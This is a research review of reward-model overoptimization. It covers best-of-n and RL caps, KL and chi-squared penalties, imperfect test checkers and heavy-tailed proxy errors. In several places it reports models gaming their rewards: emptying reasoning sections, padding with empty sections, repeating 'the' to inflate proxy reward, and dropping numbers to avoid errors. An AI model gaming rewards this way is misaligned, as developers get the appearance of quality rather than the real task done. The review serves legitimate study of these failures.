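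With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the plain average still overoptimized under best-of-n. With the other two combinations, gold reward did not fall up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and ended about 75% higher than with single proxies. Without wrong labels, the improvement was about 30%. Ensembles also helped when the individual reward models were larger or had more data.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious combinations reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered gold reward a good deal. This reduction directly measures how much gold reward is lost under a tight cap when a better proxy would allow a looser one.

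The result looked weaker on human data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of ensemble. In the first, members differed only in their final training on preferences, as in the earlier experiment. In the second, members had also been pretrained separately, and these ensembles were more diverse and worked better. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models in the ensembles beat the base policy 90% of the time with separate pretraining and 87% without it, compared with 85% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data.

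Even separately pretrained reward models shared errors. When the researchers optimized a chat assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. A summarizer trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced its chances of making a mistake. Every model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so a penalty for disagreement could not have prevented them. Ensembles can move the peak outward, but a developer who removed the cap because the members agreed would have no protection from the errors they share.

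### Where quality peaks with stronger graders

More recently, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared weak and strong graders directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using a grader to check each answer against a list of criteria. The reward was the share of criteria the answer met. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, while the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92%.

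On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316, so the step at which the first model should have stopped would have been too early for this one. However, judges who assessed overall quality without the list of criteria preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader.

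Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that could help a developer move the cap when the grader changes. They collected the model's answers with the criteria in its instructions, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the criteria. As the model learns the criteria through training, the gap between the two likelihoods narrows. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The training grader's scores kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

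A better reward model can also postpone a fall without preventing one. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the effect of more draws depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common at the very highest scores. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Above a score of 3, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones, and selection stops beating a random choice after some dozens of draws. If a better reward model raises the mean for correct answers to 2, the crossover moves to a score of 6, which matters only after tens of thousands of draws. Few developers would draw that many answers, so for most of them a cap at a few dozen draws would now only prevent gains.

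A reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how much optimization it can withstand. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that ranking every answer correctly makes a reward model optimal for best-of-n, but that such a model can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This is because best-of-n uses only the ranking, while reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the scores.

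In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. They trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two stories is better and used the verdicts to train story-writing policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first and others answered directly. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes provided the gold ratings. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on human-written stories, yet the direct judges produced the policy whose gold rating peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was 79% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82%. These results count against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that held-out error alone determines robustness, although the two kinds of judge also differed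 in how they were trained.

Larger judges raised the peak even when they were bigger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the gold rating peaked at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. All three peaks came in the last 40 or so of about 460 recorded steps, so the true peaks may come later. In a separate test of five KL penalty strengths, the weakest penalty gave a gold rating of 1,122. All four stronger penalties gave lower ratings, and the strongest gave 357.

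The gold judge may have overrated the direct judges' stories, since it also answers without reasoning. A different model preferred those stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to show a preference. And in one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line.

A stronger policy can move the peak earlier. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the recorded run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size barely affects the KL divergence at the peak. In their experiment, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps, which is evidence against explaining the conflict by larger policies moving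 faster. The two studies used different training methods and different kinds of reward model, and each tested only a few policy sizes. Until someone resolves the conflict, a developer who upgrades the policy but keeps the same judge can't assume that the old stopping point still works.

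## Tasks whose answers can be checked

For some tasks, developers have proxies that are almost never wrong. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A good test suite runs a program on many inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. When a developer optimizes against an exact checker instead of a reward model, true quality does not peak and then decline as optimization increases, so premise 1 fails.

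### Why the curve has no fall

An exact checker gives correct answers a score of 1 and all others 0. If the base policy answers correctly with probability p, then n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so best-of-n succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This can only rise with n. In terms of ranks, Q(u) is 0 for the lowest 1 − p of the ranking and 1 for the rest, so it never decreases. For a hard problem with p = 0.01:

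| Draws | Chance of success | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4.6 |

On a hard problem, a cap of ten draws loses about nine tenths of the success rate that 1,000 draws would give. On an easy problem, where each draw has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten draws succeeds 99.9% of the time, so the cap loses almost nothing.

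The divergences are lower than the 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats given by the usual best-of-n formula, because a pass/fail score leaves many ties. They approach ln(1/p), which is 4.6 nats here. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that this is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that is always correct. The policy that achieves this minimum chooses among the correct answers just as the base policy would, so it is a quantilizer with q = p. A looser quantilizer with q = 0.1 would succeed only 10% of the time.

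As with the rare harmful output discussed earlier, a KL budget of 1 nat lets a policy raise the probability of a correct proof from one in a million to 9.5%, while a pointwise bound of ten limits it to one in 100,000.

### Repeated sampling with and without a checker

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the classic experiment in *Large Language Monkeys*. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct. Coverage is also the success rate of a system with an exact checker. For 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, they then chose among the same answers by majority vote, by best-of-n with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and by a vote weighted by reward.

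For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 draws to 98.4% at 10,000. The largest gain among the other three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A cap at 100 draws gives up more than 15 percentage points with an exact checker and less than one without it, even though the model and its sampled answers are the same.

The checker for the MATH problems was a list of known solutions, which a developer would not have for new problems. Software is a more realistic case because a project's own tests can check a repair, as they do in SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported bugs in real programs. One model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. But sampling cannot help a model that almost never succeeds. The small Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests competitive programming problems, even with 10,000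 attempts.

Newer reward models still fall short of exact selection. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* rescored Brown and colleagues' answers with six highly ranked reward models. The gap between best-of-n and exact selection often widened as n grew, and some best-of-n curves fell. Scores usually varied more among wrong answers than right ones, which favours wrong answers at large n. The main exception was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, the same size and family as the one for which Gui and colleagues found no clear fall.

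A developer who puts a model's average success rate into the formula will underestimate how much a cap on draws reduces coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the same data. The Llama model's average success rate on MATH problems is 27%, so the formula predicts 96% coverage at ten draws. Measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of the benefit of further draws comes from such problems, and the gains are slow.

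Sampling can also stop once an answer passes an exact checker, because more draws can't improve on it. A cap on n therefore affects only the problems that remain unsolved. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, which used each problem's public tests as the checker, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget and saved 5% to 25% of the computing. The success rate rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the budget per problem grew from 4 to 256 units, and it was still rising at the largest budget. One unit is the computing needed for one draw from an 8-billion-parameter model.

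### What imperfect tests do

Most checkers let some wrong answers through. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed its tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Let τ be the share of correct answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. Suppose the system submits one of the passing answers at random, or nothing if none passes. Iyengar proves that it succeeds with probability

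$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right), \qquad a=\tau p, \quad s=a+f(1-p)$$

Here a is the chance that a draw is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one draw passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction a/s is the share of passing answers that are correct, and more draws can't raise it. It is therefore a ceiling on success. With p = 0.01 and τ = 1, the success rates are:

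| Wrong answers that pass | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 6% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If one wrong answer in ten passes, ten draws achieve about two thirds of the gain available from sampling, so a cap at ten gives up little. If one in a thousand passes, ten draws achieve about a tenth. The result depends on how f compares with p, so a test suite that is good enough for easy problems can set a very low ceiling on hard ones.

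Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If no wrong answer passes, the ceiling stays at 100%, and a checker that rejects half of the correct answers roughly doubles the draws needed. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected known correct solutions. False rejections do the most damage when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent proposed one repair for each software fault, and screening those repairs with a language model lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

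In this formula the curve flattens but doesn't fall. It does fall if a wrong answer that passes is worse than no answer, as when faulty code goes into use. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system 1 point for submitting a correct program, subtracted c points for a wrong one and gave 0 for submitting nothing. An attempt then gains points on average only if a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct, is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4. The system solves easy problems within a few attempts. The remaining problems are harder, and a larger share of the programs that pass on them are wrong, so further attempts lose points on average.

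The measurements used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with limited tests, and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. Premise 1 holds again for these models and tests, and the peak comes as early as it does with a poor reward model.

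The same tests can also become less reliable as policies improve. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early chat model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models are more likely to be wrong. Both findings can hold because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. If their wrong programs pass at the rates Iyengar found, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. A developer who upgrades the policy should therefore measure f again before reusing an old cap.

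Checking more than once helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar used data in which eight language models judged answers to mathematics and science questions. A third of the 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one changed success in mathematics by no more than 0.3 points. On the science questions, where repeated judgements filtered out wrong answers, taking the majority added 1.2 to 4.8 points.

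Good tests take work to produce. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, used a language model to generate tasks for training agents that use the command line. A second model flagged 76.4% of the tasks for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving the answer away. The researchers had the faulty tasks repaired before training.

### How many nats a success rate needs

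In training, a policy learns from the checker's verdicts and afterwards answers without it. The usual cap is then a KL budget or penalty. Dymetman gives the smallest divergence that raises the success rate on a prompt from p to μ:

$$\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

With a KL budget of 1 nat, a policy can reach 100% success on a problem it initially solves with probability 0.5, but only 36% on one it initially solves with probability 0.01. A budget that allows the full gain on easy problems can therefore prevent most of the possible gain on hard ones.

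When training uses a penalty instead of a fixed budget, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty (the inverse of the optimization pressure λ). Experiments on checkable tasks typically use a β of 0.01 or less, which multiplies the odds by at least e¹⁰⁰. With an ideal optimizer, such a penalty would reduce success by practically nothing. If it lowers success in practice, the loss must come from how real training works, for example from divergence caused by irrelevant changes of wording.

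### Training without a KL penalty

Several developers have removed the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, lists recent examples. The recipe for GLM-5, a 2026 model, omits it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy to measure divergence from. Lambert's general explanation is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

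Lambert also worked on *Tmax*, where the team measured the trade-off. A small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left the penalty out of the final recipe. Lambert shows another run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty for about a million attempts. Its reward climbed throughout, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

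These choices suggest that developers expect the penalty to do more harm than good. But they still keep some restraints. The GLM-5, Kimi and *Tmax* recipes all leave out parts of an update where the policy being trained has drifted too far from the version that generated the sampled answers. This limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the base policy.

Ivison and colleagues also tested their models every 100 steps and kept the version with the best benchmark score, partly because training on some datasets collapsed later on. In effect, they stopped at a measured peak. Premise 3 is much easier to satisfy on checkable tasks because a developer can measure true quality throughout training with little effort, and so has much less need to guess a cap in advance.

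Controlled comparisons disagree about whether the penalty helps. In mathematics, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty for a 1.7-billion-parameter model slightly raised accuracy with two training methods and slightly lowered it with a third. *APO* (2025) reports a clearer trade-off for models that process both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and became better at reasoning problems, but it did consistently worse on general benchmarks. A checker is exact only for the task it checks, and the penalty also protects other abilities. For questions about time-series data, *KairosVL* (2026) recommends using a penalty while the model learns to recognize patterns and removing it while the model learns to reason about them.

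In other experiments, removing the penalty did harm. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without one, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the model's answers became less varied and its accuracy soon levelled off. When β started at 0.005 and fell in stages to zero by step 80, accuracy kept improving well beyond that point. *SpatialThinker* (2025) got its best results on spatial reasoning with a β of 0.01.

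In the first two of these results, a tiny or temporary penalty was enough to keep training stable. Such a penalty restrains optimization much less than a KL budget set near the point where true reward peaks under a learned reward model. *SpatialThinker* also credits its penalty with preventing overoptimization, which is plausible because its reward covers more than the final answer.

Models can exploit such additional rewards even when the answer check is sound. In the visual-spatial experiment, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer, which still satisfied the required format. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded some outputs with extra empty sections instead of more reasoning.

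### Whether training goes beyond the base policy

A KL budget rules out more of the gains when they lie farther from the base policy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base policies with models trained from them on checkable tasks. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base policies caught up and then solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

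Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base policy could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer rested on valid reasoning. Training also seemed to narrow the range of problems a model could solve. In one run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

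If the base policy can solve a problem within 256 draws, its chance of solving it on a single draw, p, is probably not far below 1/256. Raising that chance to 1 then takes about ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats of KL divergence. In principle, a budget of 6 or 7 nats would therefore give up little of this kind of gain, while a cap at ten draws would give up a lot. Existing training methods lost far more than a budget of 6 or 7 nats would. With six different algorithms, the share of problems the trained models solved in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share the base policy solved within 256 draws.

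Dymetman offers an explanation for the loss of coverage. A checker gives the same reward to a policy that always repeats one correct answer as to one that spreads its answers over all the correct ones. A KL penalty favours the second policy, but a real model may be unable to represent it, while repeating one answer is easy to learn. Dymetman illustrates this with a model that writes sequences of three symbols, where 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. As the penalty weakened, the model concentrated over 99% of its probability on a single correct sequence. For a developer who plans to draw many samples from the trained model, this is overoptimization even though the checker is exact, because coverage falls while single-attempt success rises.

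It is unclear whether a stronger KL penalty would preserve coverage in practice. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a β of 0.001, single-attempt success hardly changed, but coverage at 128 draws was much lower than without it. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes the limit to the usual penalty, which discourages answers that the base policy rarely gives. It proposes measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the base policy to the trained one, which discourages such answers less. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, since the run in which coverage fell below its starting level had no KL penalty.

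Even without a penalty, training may stay close to the base policy, because a policy can learn only from the correct answers it samples. Lambert also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when a new task has many good solutions, reinforcement learning tends towards those with a low KL divergence from the original policy.

Yue and colleagues tested open models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base policy. Drawing 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised coverage slightly. Whether the base policy "already contains" an answer is a matter of degree, since a language model gives almost any text some probability. A proof with a base probability of e⁻⁵⁰ would take 50 nats to produce reliably, and nobody could find it by sampling from the base policy. A long training run might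 reach it by first making the intermediate steps common on easier problems, in which case a budget of 7 nats would forgo most of the gain.

A KL budget would limit the gains much more under one possibility than under the other. Yue and colleagues directly measured how likely a trained model's answers were under its base policy and found them quite likely, but they checked only two problems. Repeating the measurement on many problems with current models would give a better estimate of how many nats the gains require.

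## Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

A KL budget gives little protection if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. A policy can then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, without becoming any better. Whether this can happen depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, for every positive number s,

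$$e^{sx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

All other distributions, including the normal distribution, are light-tailed. A normally distributed value is more than 5 standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million draws, and more than 10 above practically never. The Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed. One draw in a thousand exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100.

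*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward U as the true value V plus an error X. If U is very high, either V or X must be unusually large. When only one of them is heavy-tailed, it is nearly always the large one.

### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

Suppose the error follows the Pareto distribution above, so that it averages 1.5 under the base policy. Under that policy, a fraction t⁻³ of outputs have an error above t. A new policy can raise the total probability of these outputs to 1/t and scale down the rest. Their average error is 1.5t, so they now contribute 1.5 to the overall average, whatever t is. The other outputs still contribute almost 1.5, so the average error roughly doubles.

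| t | Base probability of an error above t | New probability | Average error | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 2.98 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3.00 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

The policy needs less KL for the same gain in average error when it shifts probability toward larger errors. If the error were normal with the same variance, the same gain would take 1.5 nats. Larger gains also take little KL. Raising the probability of errors above 10,000 to 0.1% gives an average error of 16.5 for 0.02 nats.

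Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any heavy-tailed distribution. If a policy raises the probability of values above t to c/t, those values contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

If the error has an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence stays roughly constant. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

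True value hardly changes in the process if it is light-tailed. If V is normally distributed, the earlier limit of σ√(2K) means that V can change by at most 0.16 standard deviations at 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which proxy reward grows without limit while true value ends up no higher than under the base policy. They also show that a language model could in principle implement such a policy, because the reward depends only on the finished text and the model can adjust its probabilities word by word to produce any distribution over texts.

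If the proxy's error X is heavy-tailed, a KL penalty doesn't help, however strong it is. Under the penalty, the best policy would reweight outputs in proportion to e^(λU), where the proxy reward U is the true reward V plus X. This weight equals e^(λV) × e^(λX), and the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. So for any policy, another scores higher on the penalized objective.

If the error X is normal and independent of true value V, the policy reweights true value by e^(λV), just as it would with no error. If V is also normal, with standard deviation σ, its average rises by λσ², so loosening the penalty raises it without limit. The error only increases the KL divergence needed for a given gain. When V and X have equal variances, half of the KL divergence goes into raising the error, so the same divergence yields about 71% of the improvement that a perfect proxy would. Kwa and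 colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for independent, light-tailed errors.

These theorems establish which policies exist, but not which ones training will find. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which might still raise true value. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits use up more of the KL limit, and once exploits supply most of the reward, the system gains more by lowering quality to free up KL for them than by exploiting less often.

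They also produced the effect in a deliberately artificial training run. They treated one reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, adjusting the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, its answers contained "the" an enormous number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Limiting the reward to a fixed range, as some developers do, would have prevented this.

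### Selecting above a threshold

The same contrast appears when a system picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. The table compares an output whose true value is 2 points above average with an average one. It shows how many times more likely the better output is to pass the threshold, if errors are independent of true value.

| Threshold above the average true value | Pareto error | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
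|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 82 million |
| 100 | 1.06 | about 10⁸⁶ |

With a normal error, raising the threshold increasingly favours the better answer, but this advantage disappears with the Pareto error. An answer needs an error of about 100 to clear the highest threshold, so being 2 points better barely improves its chances.

Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. If the error is heavy-tailed, its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, and a mild regularity condition holds, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. With an exponential error, which is the boundary case, the better answer's advantage stays constant as the threshold rises, so average true value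 levels off if V is normally distributed.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

To see how soon the effect appears, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. They gave true value a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. They also paired each of three heavy-tailed error distributions with two distributions of true value. In five of the six pairings, true value started to fall at around 100 to 1,000 draws, and in the sixth it peaked only near the end of the range.

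Proxy reward and true value had a correlation of about 0.89 under the base policy in these simulations. A proxy can therefore correlate strongly with true value on ordinary outputs and still have errors that eventually cancel all the gains from selection. But a developer who draws 32 answers per prompt would stop well before the peak in all six pairings, so a tighter cap would only reduce their gains.

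### Which caps still limit the error

Best-of-n needs far more KL than the Pareto construction to reach the same average error. For an average of 16.5, it needs about 1,800 draws, or 6.5 nats, while the constructed policy needed 0.02 nats. The constructed policy made some outputs a billion times more likely, which a pointwise bound rules out. That bound also limits the average size of the error, just as it limits expected harm.

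The χ² divergence is a limit of intermediate strength. It averages the same probability ratios as KL divergence but without taking logarithms:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

This is why the χ² divergence grew from 100 to 1,000 in the Pareto example while the KL divergence shrank. For any quantity with standard deviation σ under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in its average to at most σ√χ². The Pareto error has a variance of 0.75, so its average can rise by at most 0.87 if χ² is capped at 1. This limit requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed errors lack.

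| Tail of the error | KL budget limits the average error | χ² budget limits it | Pointwise bound limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P(X > x) = x⁻³ | No | Yes | Yes |
| P(X > x) = x⁻¹·⁵ | No | No | Yes |

If the error's tail is so heavy that the average error is infinite under the base policy, even a pointwise bound can't limit that average. When Kwa and colleagues simulated an error of this kind, best-of-n never noticeably improved true value.

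KL divergence, χ² divergence and pointwise bounds correspond to different orders of the Rényi divergence. Order 1 gives KL divergence, order 2 corresponds to χ², and infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* shows that capping the divergence at any order above 1 keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), even with θ below 1. The x⁻³ tail is heavier than these and needs an order above 1.5.

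### What χ² regularization guarantees and costs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to turn a χ² limit into a guarantee about true reward. They assume only that proxy reward and true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

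To derive this, we standardize both rewards and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder is the part of the proxy that true reward doesn't explain, and it has variance 1 − r². The remainder's average can therefore change by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any further gain in proxy reward must come from an increase in true reward. The error doesn't have to be independent of true reward for this to hold.

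Relying on this guarantee can mean stopping too early. Suppose r = 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed. Best-of-n has a χ² divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1, so the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.71 standard deviations, at about ten draws. Above roughly 57 draws, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. If the errors are normal and independent, the true gain is 1.39 standard deviations at ten draws and 2.92 at 1,000. A developer who stopped at ten draws would then get less than half the gain of best-of-1,000.

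Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain. In those cases, a developer who insisted on a guarantee would keep the base policy and miss the improvement.

One study tested χ² and KL penalties on a chat model and in four simulated environments. For the chat model, the best χ² setting reached a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL setting 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that χ² works better.

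In the other environments, the choice of where to measure divergence mattered more. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose eventually becomes very different. Penalizing divergence in the actions gave no improvement over the base policy, but penalizing divergence in how often the system reached each state and took each action there worked well.

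Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward in three of the environments, which allows an estimate of how much improvement was lost under the penalties. With the best penalty, training on the proxy achieved about 85% of the available improvement in traffic control and diabetes care, but only 21% in managing a pandemic. These figures are favourable to penalties, since the researchers chose the penalty settings using the true reward. The shortfall comes partly from the penalty and partly from the flawed proxy.

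In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, selection with a χ² penalty also levelled off early and missed gains where the reward model was reliable. The rewards they call "heavy-tailed" cluster near a fixed maximum, so their results don't show how selection behaves when errors can be arbitrarily large.

### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its scores always have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. It matters only whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach.

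Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were more ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic base policy than one that produces random tokens. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would usually make the total score heavy-tailed too.

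Samples of this size would probably miss very rare errors. If one text in a million had an enormous score, 16,000 samples would have a 1.6% chance of including one. So Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find attacks on chat models. The strings it found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text and were extremely unlikely under the base policy. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and gain about 0.026 points of reward. Best-of-n with 1.7 million draws has the same KL.

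More recent measurements also show little sign of heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* fitted several distributions to reward models' scores for mathematics answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal distribution passed a standard test of fit for 45% of the sets of correct answers. Student's t-distribution, which allows heavier tails, did no better at 44%. A normal distribution with added skew passed for 65%, so the main departure from normality in these scores was asymmetry.

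This evidence is reassuring about KL budgets for ordinary reward models, but it covers only a few models and doesn't include a capable system deliberately trying to find errors. Kwa and colleagues think future sources of reward could well have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

### Why quality falls without heavy tails

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value can't explain the falls that Gao and colleagues, among others, measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error probably depends on true value. They also mention that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models.

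If a proxy's errors are independent of true value, heavy tails can cancel the gain from selecting by proxy rank, but they can't make average quality worse than under the base policy. This is because, for any given error, a better answer has a higher score and is at least as likely to be selected. Huang and colleagues' weakest reward model reduced accuracy below that of the base policy at 8,192 draws, so its errors must have been related to correctness.

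Correlation between true value and error is not enough to make true value rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study the case in which the two are jointly normal. If true value varies more than the error, it keeps growing with stronger selection, whatever the correlation. More generally, the average true value of jointly normal outputs is a linear function of proxy reward, so it can't change direction.

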